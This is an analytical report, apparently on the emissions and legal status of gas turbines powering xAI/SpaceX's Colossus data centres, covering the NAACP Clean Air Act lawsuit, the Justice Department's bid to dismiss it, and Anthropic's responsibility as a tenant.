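Joshi estimates that the 500 MW of turbines xAI added in the spring of 2026 raised Colossus 2's emissions from 3.1 million to about 5.1 million tonnes of CO2e a year. He doesn't show his calculation, but two rough checks support the higher figure.

The first uses the 46 turbines that the regulator counted in May. They had a capacity of about 1,000 MW and would produce about 8.7 TWh if they ran at full power all year. Emissions of 5.1 million tonnes would then mean 0.58 tonnes per MWh, which is within the range for these turbines.

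The second estimate is based on the chips. If Colossus 2 uses as much electricity per megawatt of computing hardware as Colossus 1, its 946 MW needs about 8.1 TWh a year. At 0.6 tonnes per MWh, that comes to 4.8 million tonnes of emissions a year.

The SELC's estimate of 7 to 8 million tons is probably too high, because it assumes that all 59 turbines run all the time. The 69 turbines there in July could have generated almost 16 TWh in a year, about twice what the chips seem to need, so many of them must be spares or run at part load. By WPLN's comparison, 7 million tons would make the company's data centres the second-largest source of greenhouse gases among power plants in TVA's region, behind only the Cumberland coal plant. At about 5 million tons, Colossus 2 would also rank behind the Shawnee coal plant in Kentucky, which emitted 5.8 million tons in 2023.

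Anthropic's original share of Colossus 2 was probably about a quarter, which would put its emissions there at about 1.2 million tonnes a year, close to the total for Colossus 1. The May 2026 expansion increased the number of chips Anthropic rented by only about half, but it roughly doubled the emissions from the chips' electricity. Anthropic has since agreed to pay much more, so its share of the emissions may also have grown.

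### Does Colossus cancel out Tesla's savings?

The claim that Colossus will probably undo everything Tesla's cars save rests on a count of gas turbines. Joshi and an analyst who asked to remain anonymous estimated that those already operating at all the sites emitted 5.1 million tonnes a year, and that the 86 they expected in the end would emit 11.3 million. (The 5.1 million is the same as his later figure for Colossus 2 alone, apparently by coincidence.)

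The total is based on a count of turbines, so it leaves out the grid electricity at Colossus 1, and Joshi's mistake about the solar panels doesn't inflate it. But the count of 86 turbines may be too high. The permanent plant in Southaven has 41 and the permit for Colossus 1 allows 15, which leaves 30 that must be temporary machines or ones that xAI might install later. Joshi doesn't say which. If they are temporary, he has counted some of the electricity twice, because the permanent turbines are meant to replace them.

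Even so, 11.3 million tonnes is not absurd. Epoch AI's projection for early 2027 implies that the two sites together will use about 16 TWh a year. Generating all of that with simple-cycle turbines would emit about 9.6 million tonnes a year. But if TVA does supply Colossus 2 with a gigawatt around the clock, the estimate looks much too high, because the total for both sites would be roughly 6 to 8 million tonnes, depending on whether average or marginal grid emissions are used.

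The estimate of Tesla's savings is the weaker half of the comparison. Greenly's estimate covers only 2023, and is between 51 and 67 per cent of the 20 million tonnes that Tesla claimed for that year. If the same percentages applied to Tesla's larger claim for 2024, the real saving would be between 16 and 21 million tonnes. Joshi's 11.3 million tonnes would cancel out between 53 and 69 per cent of that. If TVA supplied a gigawatt, the share would fall to between a quarter and a half.

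The news site Electrek made a similar comparison using a lower figure for xAI, 6 million tonnes a year. It found that the data centres could undo 19 per cent of the savings Tesla claimed, or 42 to 59 per cent of the savings Greenly estimated. This is easier to defend than Joshi's claim, and it is still a large share for two data centres and a power plant.

Joshi acknowledges that savings like Tesla's are hard to measure because they depend on a comparison with a world without the product, which nobody can observe. Tesla's figure also includes its solar panels and batteries, although Joshi's May essay mentions only the cars. The petrol that Tesla drivers would otherwise have burned can only be estimated, so the savings are less certain than the turbines' emissions, which come from a measurable amount of gas.

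## Whether the turbines are legal

Both sides agree that xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven without air permits, but they disagree about whether it needed them. Local regulators told the company that it didn't, and the residents' lawyers argue that federal law gave the regulators no power to say so. The answer differs between the two sites, and at Southaven between the temporary and permanent turbines.

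### What the Clean Air Act requires

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the EPA sets national limits for pollutants such as ozone, PM2.5 and nitrogen dioxide, and each state writes a plan for staying within them. Federal courts can enforce a plan once the EPA approves it, which is why a federal judge is deciding what Mississippi's rules mean.

In 1977 Congress began requiring a permit before anyone could build a major new source of air pollution. For a plant like the one in Southaven, "major" means having the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. (A separate operating permit has a lower threshold of 100 tons.) The applicant must show with computer models that the plant won't push pollution over the national air quality limits, and the public must have a chance to comment. The applicant must also install the "best available control technology",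 which the regulator chooses case by case after weighing the cost. Earthjustice says such controls would cut the turbines' NOx by about 90 per cent.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against xAI, estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold. That averages only 63 tons per turbine, but regulators normally treat machines on one site with one owner as a single plant. The complaint also estimates 19 tons of formaldehyde, above the 10 tons at which stricter rules for toxic pollutants begin. These are a plaintiff's figures, but the NOx estimate would have to be nearly seven times too high for the plant to fall below the threshold. So unless the turbines are exempt, xAI almost certainly needed a permit before it installed them.

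### The mobile-source exemption

Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources", a term that normally covers cars, trains and construction equipment. On 25 July 2025 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice-president of operations, emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the turbines the company planned to use. The department replied four days later that the turbines would not need a permit. It considered them mobile because each would stay on its trailer, and temporary because each would be on site for less than 12 months. The first three arrived on 1 August.

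This exchange is the best evidence in xAI's favour, because the company asked before it installed anything and got a written answer. But the department can only apply the exemptions in the federally approved plan, and the NAACP points out that none of the plan's fifteen exemptions covers temporary equipment. xAI's defence therefore depends on whether the turbines count as "mobile".

The NAACP argues in three steps that the turbines are not mobile. First, an engine counts as stationary under the Act if the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources cover it. Second, those standards cover every turbine that burns at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, or about 3 MW of heat, and even the smallest turbines in Southaven burn roughly ten times as much. Third, the EPA defines a stationary turbine as one that neither propels itself nor moves while it works, and says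 it may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability", so putting the turbines on trailers does not make them mobile.

The EPA restated its position in a new rule on 15 January 2026. It warned that an exemption could mean "no emission standards at all" for such machines, in a passage quoted by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight in its investigation *'A different set of rules'*. A lorry needs no air permit, but its engine has to meet federal emission standards. A large turbine that counted as a vehicle could avoid both the permit and the standards.

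Mississippi's regulator told the newsroom Floodlight that the new rule left permit decisions to the states and changed nothing in Southaven. Nearly two weeks after the rule came out, Floodlight's thermal images showed 15 unpermitted turbines running there. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, looked at the images and called this "a violation of the law". The EPA's written position favoured the residents, but the agency helped xAI by declining to discuss the turbines and referring questions about permits to local authorities.

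The turbines are also not very mobile in the everyday sense. The plaintiffs claim that each weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI laid concrete pads for them, connected gas and power lines, and fitted the smaller turbines with exhaust stacks about three storeys high. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the SELC, told Mississippi Today that turbines need air permits "whatever you want to call them", as DeSoto County News reported.

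### Colossus 1's permit

Officials in Shelby County, Tennessee, also said that the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 needed no permit. Their reasoning, similar to Mississippi's, was that the turbines would stay for less than a year. But the first ones were there by 12 June 2024, so any of those still on the site a year later no longer qualified for the exemption the county relied on.

In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Groups represented by the SELC appealed to the local air pollution control board that month, but the appeal didn't stop the turbines. Floodlight filmed some of the 15 running in late January 2026.

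The permit made the site's later operation lawful, unless someone overturns it. It didn't settle whether xAI had broken the law during the previous year, when the company had as many as 35 turbines there. No court seems to have ruled on that, and the NAACP's lawsuit covers only Southaven. By the time Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the site had fewer turbines than the permit allowed.

### Temporary and permanent turbines in Southaven

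Mississippi issued an air permit on 10 March 2026 for the permanent plant's 41 turbines. Floodlight reported that, according to xAI's application, the plant could release more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and about 1,300 tons of health-damaging pollutants a year. The NAACP (2026) complained that officials had made the decision at a hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven.

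The permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines. It also doesn't protect xAI from liability for anything it did before, because under Mississippi's rules a company with a permit is still liable for building or running equipment unlawfully. Some of the permanent turbines are the same model as the temporary ones, so in the state's view a machine that needs a permit to stay for years can sit on a trailer for a few months without one.

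The oldest temporary turbines reached 12 months on the site on 1 August 2026. Because the permanent plant was late, the state allowed some of the temporary turbines to run for another five months, as Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. The oldest could therefore be there for 17 months. The regulator still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules, but it can no longer rely on its original definition of "temporary" for those that have passed 12 months.

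### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private parties enforce it through a "citizen suit" when the authorities don't. The plaintiffs usually have to give 60 days' notice, and the EPA or the state can block the suit by bringing and diligently pursuing its own case. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch, represented by Earthjustice and the SELC, gave notice on 13 February 2026. Neither the EPA nor the state sued, and on 14 April the NAACP filed its case in the federal court for northern Mississippi against xAI and MZX Tech, the subsidiary that owns the site.

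The complaint concerned the 27 turbines xAI had installed by the end of 2025, but the company has since added many more. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the NAACP is asking the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available controls and impose a penalty for every day of violation.

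The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026 would therefore carry a maximum penalty of about $57 million. Anthropic would pay that much rent in little more than half a day at the October price. A court could multiply the total by finding several violations a day, but an order to switch off the turbines would still be a much bigger threat to SpaceX than the fines.

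The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May, the day Anthropic announced its deal. The injunction would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. By then xAI had added more unpermitted turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. The court scheduled a hearing for 24 August. In late October Lin still described a ban as something the NAACP had asked for, and the turbines were still running.

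### The government's attempt to end the case

On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* notes that the federal government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it.

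The motion drew attention for its national security claims. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer at the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He also said that limits on Grok's energy supply or on reserve computing capacity would severely affect many of the department's tools. Mississippi added that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

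These claims show that the military uses Grok. They are weaker evidence that it needs all the Southaven turbines, because by June SpaceX had rented about 325,000 chips to Anthropic. SpaceX could answer that it had kept the right to take the capacity back, but it would have to give 90 days' notice. The military's need for Grok also doesn't justify leaving the turbines without catalysts, although fitting them takes time.

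The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that its reasons for wanting the case dismissed "do not dictate" whether the court should dismiss it, and argued that judges should not review those reasons. It said that enforcing federal law belongs to the president under Article II of the Constitution. The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and the department argued that the right to join includes the right to end the case. It also stressed that any penalties would go to the U.S. Treasury, not the NAACP.

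The closest precedent was *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let the government dismiss a whistleblower's fraud case. The NAACP replied that the fraud law's wording is materially different, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The reply is strong because the Clean Air Act lacks the fraud law's explicit provision letting the government dismiss a case over the whistleblower's objection. A whistleblower also sues on the government's behalf to recover the government's money, while the NAACP's members are complaining about the air they breathe.

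In July the government added the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to its motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described this as correcting an apparent mistake. The Act gives the right to intervene to the administrator, but the Justice Department had first filed for the United States alone. The EPA was now asking a court to throw out a case against 27 turbines, six months after warning that an exemption could leave such turbines without any emission standards.

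By September Judge Debra Brown had still not ruled on the motion. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed on 18 September to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. The appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and Brown held that the appeal was premature.

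She ruled on 19 October that the administrator could join the case but couldn't end it. She wrote that the EPA's role as a primary enforcer didn't give the government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation", and that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments chose not to act. This reading fits the rules for citizen suits, which let the government block a suit by diligently pursuing its own. Congress would have had little reason to include that rule if the government could end any case by objecting.

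Brown gave the government until 23 October to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. In that pleading, the government asked her to declare that the NAACP's case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", an argument she had rejected four days earlier. *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the filing. The government probably filed the pleading mainly to preserve the argument for a later appeal.

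The government may do better in the Fifth Circuit. Its June brief quoted Edith Jones, a judge on that court, who wrote in a dissent in a 2024 Clean Air Act case that the law allows citizen suits "only with the consent of governing authorities". Her dissent isn't binding, but at least one judge on the court already agrees with the government's main point.

### The ruling on "mobile sources"

xAI had asked Brown to dismiss the case on grounds of its own, and she refused on 30 October. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Mississippi's plan adopts federal rules, and under those rules the plant isn't mobile. Brown accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court didn't have to follow it.

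xAI had also argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they hand the president's powers to private groups. Brown disagreed. People who sue in their own name over harm to themselves, she wrote, "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". She also found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, according to a passage from her opinion reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

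The ruling removes xAI's main defence in this court, but it doesn't establish that xAI broke the law. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether they would be enough to win. The NAACP still has to prove what xAI installed and how much the turbines could emit. Much of its evidence comes from emails in which xAI's own consultants told the regulator which machines had arrived and when, so the company may find the basic facts hard to dispute.

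As of early November 2026, no court had found a violation, imposed a penalty or ordered xAI to stop the turbines. The July 2025 letter could still help xAI if the case reaches penalties, because judges consider whether a company acted in good faith. Delay also helps xAI, because the last temporary turbines are due to be gone by July 2027 and a final judgment could easily come later. The NAACP could then still win penalties, but an order to switch off those turbines would have no practical effect.

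### Is "illegal" the right word?

Critics freely call the turbines illegal. Joshi described the new Southaven turbines that way in May, and Earthjustice refers without qualification to a "massive illegal power plant". How fair the description is depends on which turbines they mean.

| Turbines | Air permit | Regulator's position | Is "illegal" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, before July 2025 | None | No permit needed | Arguable, but no court seems to have ruled |
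| Colossus 1, since July 2025 | County permit for 15 | Permitted | No, unless someone overturns the permit |
| Southaven, temporary | None | Exempt as mobile and temporary | Probably, but no court has found a violation |
| Southaven, permanent | State permit for 41 | Permitted | No, unless someone overturns the permit |

In May, critics' claim that the temporary turbines in Southaven were illegal was still in dispute. The EPA's definitions and its January rule gave the claim good support, but the state regulator had said the opposite in writing and no judge had considered the question. The critics' position has been much stronger since 30 October, when a federal judge rejected the exemption xAI had relied on. xAI would now need another reason why a plant that could emit this much pollution didn't require a permit.

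"Unpermitted" is still safer than "illegal", since nobody disputes it. Earthjustice is a lawyer for one side and can be expected to state its case as fact, but a journalist or analyst should say that the turbines are allegedly illegal, or that a judge has rejected the company's main defence. The turbines at Colossus 1 when Anthropic rented it had a permit, so calling them illegal would be wrong.

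The October rulings may also affect how people judge the earlier period at Colossus 1. Brown was interpreting Mississippi's plan, so her decision doesn't bind anyone in Tennessee. But she relied on federal rules, and the county's reason for exempting turbines in Memphis was much the same as the one she rejected.

### Could Anthropic be liable?

Anthropic isn't a defendant, and its direct legal risk looks small. A plant's "owners and operators" must get the permit, according to the injunction brief published by Earthjustice (2026). The NAACP alleges that MZX Tech owns the land and the turbines, and that xAI operates the turbines because it managed and directed decisions about their pollution. That wording closely follows the test in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about liability for toxic waste, in which the Supreme Court held that an operator must manage, direct or conduct the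 operations that relate to pollution. Renting chips that run on a plant's electricity falls well short of meeting that test.

The NAACP filed its complaint three weeks before Anthropic's deal, so the company's absence from the complaint proves little about its liability. To add Anthropic later, the NAACP would need evidence that the company had a say in how SpaceX runs the turbines. The contracts could contain such evidence, though nothing public suggests they do. Fear of liability would be a poor reason for Anthropic not to ask for catalysts as a condition of its lease. Customers often set environmental standards for suppliers without running their plants, so Anthropic could probably insist on catalysts without becoming an operator.

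Anthropic's indirect risks are greater. If Brown ordered the temporary turbines to stop, Anthropic could lose computing capacity at Colossus 2, and who bore the cost would depend on the contracts. The new grid connection reduces that risk if it supplies as much power as Musk says. The NAACP's lawyers could also subpoena Anthropic for documents about its electricity use or its discussions with SpaceX, since US courts can order third parties to produce evidence.

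Anthropic can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about the dispute. It signed or amended its agreements with SpaceX between May and October, while the lawsuit was under way, and filed its prospectus a week after the judge refused to let the government end the case. This knowledge is relevant to judging the company's conduct, but knowing about an alleged violation doesn't by itself make a customer liable under the Clean Air Act.

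## Would the turbines run without Anthropic?

An obvious reply to the critics is that the turbines would be burning the same gas whoever rented the chips. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made this argument in public. It has three premises, and people usually leave the last one unstated:

1. SpaceX had already built the data centres when Anthropic rented them.
2. If Anthropic hadn't rented the chips, someone else would have used them about as heavily.
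3. Anthropic's rent doesn't lead SpaceX to build more.

SpaceX had finished Colossus 1 and would probably have found another use for the chips before long. The argument that the turbines would run without Anthropic is weakest where it concerns money.

### What SpaceX had already built

Colossus 1 reached its present size in 2025. Epoch AI saw no major changes there between February and mid-June 2026, apart from new solar panels next to the building. So Anthropic can't have caused xAI to convert the factory, or to bring in the 35 turbines that residents were fighting in 2025.

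But a finished data centre's pollution varies with use. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so the amount of gas the site burns depends partly on how heavily its tenant uses it.

A satellite photographed 59 temporary turbines at Colossus 2 about a week before SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic's lease included the site. Those turbines weren't there for Anthropic either. The claim that the turbines would run without Anthropic is weaker for later months, because SpaceX kept adding chips and turbines over the summer. By October Anthropic had more than doubled its monthly commitment, possibly to rent chips that SpaceX hadn't yet installed in May.

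### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, Bloomberg, 2026) gave the fullest account of SpaceX's reasons, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses working as one. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two, and its network equipment was ageing, so data took too long to travel between them. It also mixed older and newer Nvidia chips, whereas the other campuses' chips were more uniform.

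Both problems matter for training because the chips work together on one huge calculation. They have to exchange results constantly, and fast chips sit idle until slow ones finish. The problems matter much less for inference, since a small group of chips can answer a user's request without using chips on another campus. Tom's Hardware made the same point about the mixed chips, which suited Anthropic's purposes better than Musk's.

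SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg, but its public statements fit the account. Musk said in May that training had already moved to Colossus 2, and the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) reproduced confirms that SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, there. Colossus 1 had therefore lost its main use. Serving Grok's users wouldn't have filled it if the analyst Antoine Chkaiban was right that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, though revenue is a rough guide because many people use Grok free. The Deep Dive reported that SpaceX described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

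It is less clear how much of the capacity was unused. Constantin (2026) wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own models. Ludlow said, more mildly, that SpaceX was not "fully" using it. Any work SpaceX was still doing there had to move, most likely to Colossus 2 and its gas turbines.

These facts explain why SpaceX was happy to rent to a rival, but they don't help Anthropic's defence, because the emptier the site was, the more Anthropic's arrival added to its electricity use. If Colossus 1 would have drawn half as much power without a tenant, its average would have been about 165 MW instead of 331. If the grid supplies 160 MW, the lower of the two available estimates, the site would hardly have needed its turbines, which have to supply 171 MW when the site is fully used. Nearly all the exhaust from the site would then result from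 Anthropic's computing.

That example assumes that SpaceX uses grid power first and gas only for the rest, which may not be the case. Alderson estimates that a year's gas for 300 MW would cost about $90 million, compared with $160 million for grid electricity, although the gas figure excludes the cost of the turbines.

### Would another tenant have come?

The defence therefore works only if another customer would have replaced Anthropic, and there is good evidence that SpaceX could have found one. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) called compute "the scarce resource fueling the AI race". SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it expected to sign "additional similar services contracts", according to The Deep Dive. In early June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. Later that month Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source models,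 agreed to pay $150 million a month from July.

These customers weren't competing for Colossus 1, though. Reflection is renting newer chips at Colossus 2, and Google's deal also mainly concerns that site, according to Wccftech. Their contracts show strong demand for SpaceX's best chips, but they are weaker evidence that anyone else wanted Colossus 1's 220,000 mostly older chips, which are connected by a slow network.

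The prices suggest the same thing. Google is paying about $8,400 a month per chip, more than twice Anthropic's original average of $3,850. Alderson suspects that Google is getting newer chips. If Anthropic was paying Google's rate for its 105,000 or so chips at Colossus 2, that would leave about $370 million a month for Colossus 1, or $1,700 per chip. This split is only a guess, but it would put the rent for Colossus 1 at $4.5 billion a year, not far from the $3 billion to $4 billion that Chkaiban estimated when the deal covered Colossus 1 alone.

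Even at that price, SpaceX had good reason to keep the chips in use. It had already paid for them, and Roytburg reported that electricity was the only large running cost. At Alderson's grid price, it would cost about $13 million a month. SpaceX could have cut the rent by 90 per cent and still covered the electricity bill almost three times over. Chkaiban said Musk would not want "multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle". If no single company had wanted the whole site, several smaller ones could have rented parts of it for inference.

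SpaceX might also have used the chips itself. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November Musk warned his engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence. But the warning is partly a result of the rentals, since SpaceX loses more money on a wasted chip when a customer would pay for it. It doesn't prove that SpaceX would have been as careful without the rentals.

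Without Anthropic, Colossus 1 would probably have been busy again within months. Anthropic's rental would then have added pollution mainly during the gap, plus any difference between its use of the chips and the next tenant's. Google and Reflection could each make the same argument, because any tenant can be replaced when chips are scarce. But SpaceX builds data centres because it expects tenants, so the effect of their demand has to be judged by what SpaceX builds next.

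### What the rent pays for

Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month would equal Epoch AI's $12.9 billion estimate of Colossus 1's cost in a little over ten months, but the rent also covers part of Colossus 2. If the companies divided the rent evenly among the chips, Colossus 1 would take about 15 months to earn back its cost. If the older chips are as cheap as the comparison with Google suggests, it would take nearly three years.

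Other estimates vary because they count different things. Alderson put the cost of SpaceX's data centres at about $40 billion and calculated that the rents from Anthropic and Google would together repay it in 18 months, not counting running costs and wear. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* gave a payback time of 2.2 months, even after doubling the cost SpaceX had disclosed. If that calculation used the full rent, the disclosed cost was only about $1.4 billion, far too little to include all the chips.

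Rent that repays the cost of an existing data centre does not itself add to emissions. It adds to them only if it leads SpaceX to build or run more than it otherwise would, and the accounts give mixed evidence on whether it does.

| Period in 2026 | SpaceX's capital spending | Income from renting out chips |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $7.72 billion on AI | Before Anthropic's deal |
| April to June | $15.8 billion on AI | $1.6 billion from agreements signed that quarter |
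| July to September | $19.6 billion across the company | About $5 billion from Anthropic alone |

The figures for the first two quarters come from Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* and SiliconANGLE (2026). The figure for third-quarter capital spending comes from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Anthropic's contribution is 34.5 per cent of that quarter's revenue, assuming Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts.

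SpaceX was expanding before Anthropic paid it anything. In the spring its spending on AI doubled, to about ten times what the new rental agreements brought in, so the money must have come mostly from elsewhere. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described the order as capital first, then capacity, then revenue. By the summer, however, Anthropic's payments equalled about a quarter of SpaceX's spending on new equipment and buildings. That share is too large to dismiss, although none of these figures links the money to a particular turbine.

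The deal probably mattered more to SpaceX for helping it raise money than for the cash it brought in. Analysts told Roytburg that it gave SpaceX a well-known AI customer just before it sold shares to the public. If a rival will pay for the chips, investors have less reason to worry that Grok can't use them all. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reported that analysts sharply raised their forecasts of SpaceX's capital spending after its first results as a public company. By October they expected it to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in the 2028 financial year, with much of the money borrowed.

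The effect is limited partly because the contracts are easy to leave. The agreements SpaceX signed in the spring contained $14.1 billion of contracted sales, far less than the headline totals. Building also depends on more than money. The new engineering team Musk put in charge of the data centres is working in a way that could slow their expansion, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

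SpaceX nevertheless raised its target in October to at least 13 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2027, from 1.4 GW in June. Rent from Anthropic, its largest customer, probably influenced that decision, because a company deciding whether to build more data centres looks at what tenants are paying for the last ones. Nobody can say how many of those gigawatts depend on Anthropic, or how many will run on gas.

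### Causing harm and profiting from it

Critics often fail to distinguish between the claims that Anthropic causes extra pollution, that it profits from existing pollution, and that it could use its position to reduce pollution. The argument that another tenant would replace Anthropic answers only the first claim, and only in part. It may be nearly right for Colossus 1, but it is weaker for Colossus 2, where SpaceX was still building as Anthropic's commitment grew.

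The argument that the turbines would run without Anthropic doesn't answer the complaint about profit. A shop that sells clothes from a dangerous factory can't excuse itself by showing that another shop would have bought them. Anthropic earns money by serving customers with chips that run partly on gas turbines, and people nearby breathe the exhaust, even if the exhaust would have been the same with Google as the tenant. The complaint is more serious in Southaven, where most of the temporary turbines had neither a permit nor catalysts in July, than at Colossus 1, where the turbines have a permit that requires catalysts.

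People who care only about consequences may dismiss this complaint, since refusing the deal wouldn't have made anyone's air cleaner if another company had taken it. They should then care even more about whether Anthropic could get SpaceX to run the sites differently.

### What could Anthropic demand?

Anthropic is unusually important to SpaceX, its landlord. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, "Customer B" supplied 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the spring and 34.5 per cent in the summer. Few suppliers could lose a third of their revenue without trouble. Cleaner power would also be cheap compared with the rent, so Anthropic could have offered to pay the difference. It could have asked SpaceX to fit catalysts to the remaining temporary turbines, or to agree to run the dirtiest ones only in emergencies.

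The exit clause weakens the leverage Anthropic gets from paying so much rent. Either side can give 90 days' notice after an initial period, so if Anthropic threatened to leave, SpaceX could let it go and rent the chips to someone else. Musk has said that "we might need it back at some point". Padovan's *From Claude to Colossus* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's other suppliers, which makes a threat to leave more believable, but in May none of them could offer as much capacity as quickly.

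Anyone who defends the deal by saying that SpaceX could easily find another tenant must also accept that Anthropic has less power to demand changes. If tenants are hard to find, Anthropic has more power, but its rental also adds more pollution. Even with other tenants waiting, though, Anthropic would have some power, because a landlord would probably rather fit some catalysts than move its biggest customer out and lose weeks of rent.

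Anthropic's best opportunities to ask for concessions came when it was signing agreements with SpaceX. In May it badly needed chips, but SpaceX also badly needed a customer to show investors before its June share sale. Between then and October the companies repeatedly amended their agreements while the rent more than doubled, and a customer offering that much extra money can usually ask for something in return.

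Whether Anthropic did ask is unknown. The August report of its conversations in Memphis mentioned no such request, and the contracts are not public.

A threat by Anthropic to leave would now come late for the people of Southaven. Under the October terms, the company must stay in at least one of the two agreements until the end of May 2027, and SpaceX has to retire the last temporary turbines by July.

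## Whether the deal is typical of how Anthropic gets its power

Joshi argued in May that the Colossus deal was typical of Anthropic, and one of his main pieces of evidence was a policy paper the company had published in July 2025. The paper was weaker evidence than he suggested. Anthropic's later prospectus and its reported purchase of its own gas generators support his argument better.

### The July 2025 energy paper

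Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) lists ways for the US government to get data centres and power plants built faster. The company expected the country's AI industry to need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028, and a single training run to need a 5 GW data centre. Its proposals include leasing federal land, shortening environmental reviews, and cutting the wait to connect a power plant to the grid from 4–6 years to 2–3 years.

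Anthropic wanted an "all of the above" approach that let developers buy whatever kind of power suited them. It thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for training sites over the next few years. For solar, it suggested reusing a federal study that covers more than 30 million acres. It asked for faster permits for gas, geothermal and nuclear plants. It also wanted a government reserve of equipment, including gas turbines, and loans to protect nuclear developers against cost overruns. It considered new reactors impractical before 2028.

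In May, Joshi wrongly wrote that Anthropic had urged the government to set a target for "a minimum amount of new fossil gas generation". The phrase he quoted, "notional targets for natural gas projects", introduces a list of dates for projects on federal land, and Anthropic gave similar dates for solar and geothermal.

| Source | Leases signed | Reviews and permits finished | Construction finished |
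|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and storage | December 2025 | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Gas | December 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal | December 2025 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

On this timetable the solar plants would be ready most of a year before the gas plants. The closest thing to a minimum is a suggested goal of 1 GW of new "baseload" power in every western state by 2026. Baseload plants run around the clock, so nuclear and geothermal would qualify as well as gas.

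Joshi's more recent version, in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, drops the minimum amount but still describes Anthropic as "promising" to begin design work on gas plants by the end of 2026. Anthropic was proposing a timetable for the whole industry, not making a promise, and the date it suggested was for finishing the design work.

Ten months before it rented Colossus 1, Anthropic also suggested in the paper that the EPA explore letting states write national security exemptions into New Source Review, the Clean Air Act's system of permits for new sources of pollution. The NAACP accuses xAI of running the Southaven turbines without such a permit, and residents say that kind of permit should have protected them. Anthropic also wanted the EPA to consider making it easier for data centres to run their backup generators outside emergencies. However, it thought the normal permit process might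 be fast enough in many cases, and it listed minimal harm to communities among the criteria for choosing a site.

### Gas in the prospectus

By October 2026 Anthropic was planning to use gas itself. *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), an article in Marcellus Drilling News, highlighted a section of Anthropic's prospectus headed "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", which disclosed that some planned data centres would have their own gas-fired plants. The publication, which serves gas drillers in the north-eastern United States, enthusiastically welcomed the disclosure. It reported that Anthropic was less worried about finding gas than about getting enough pipeline capacity to deliver it.

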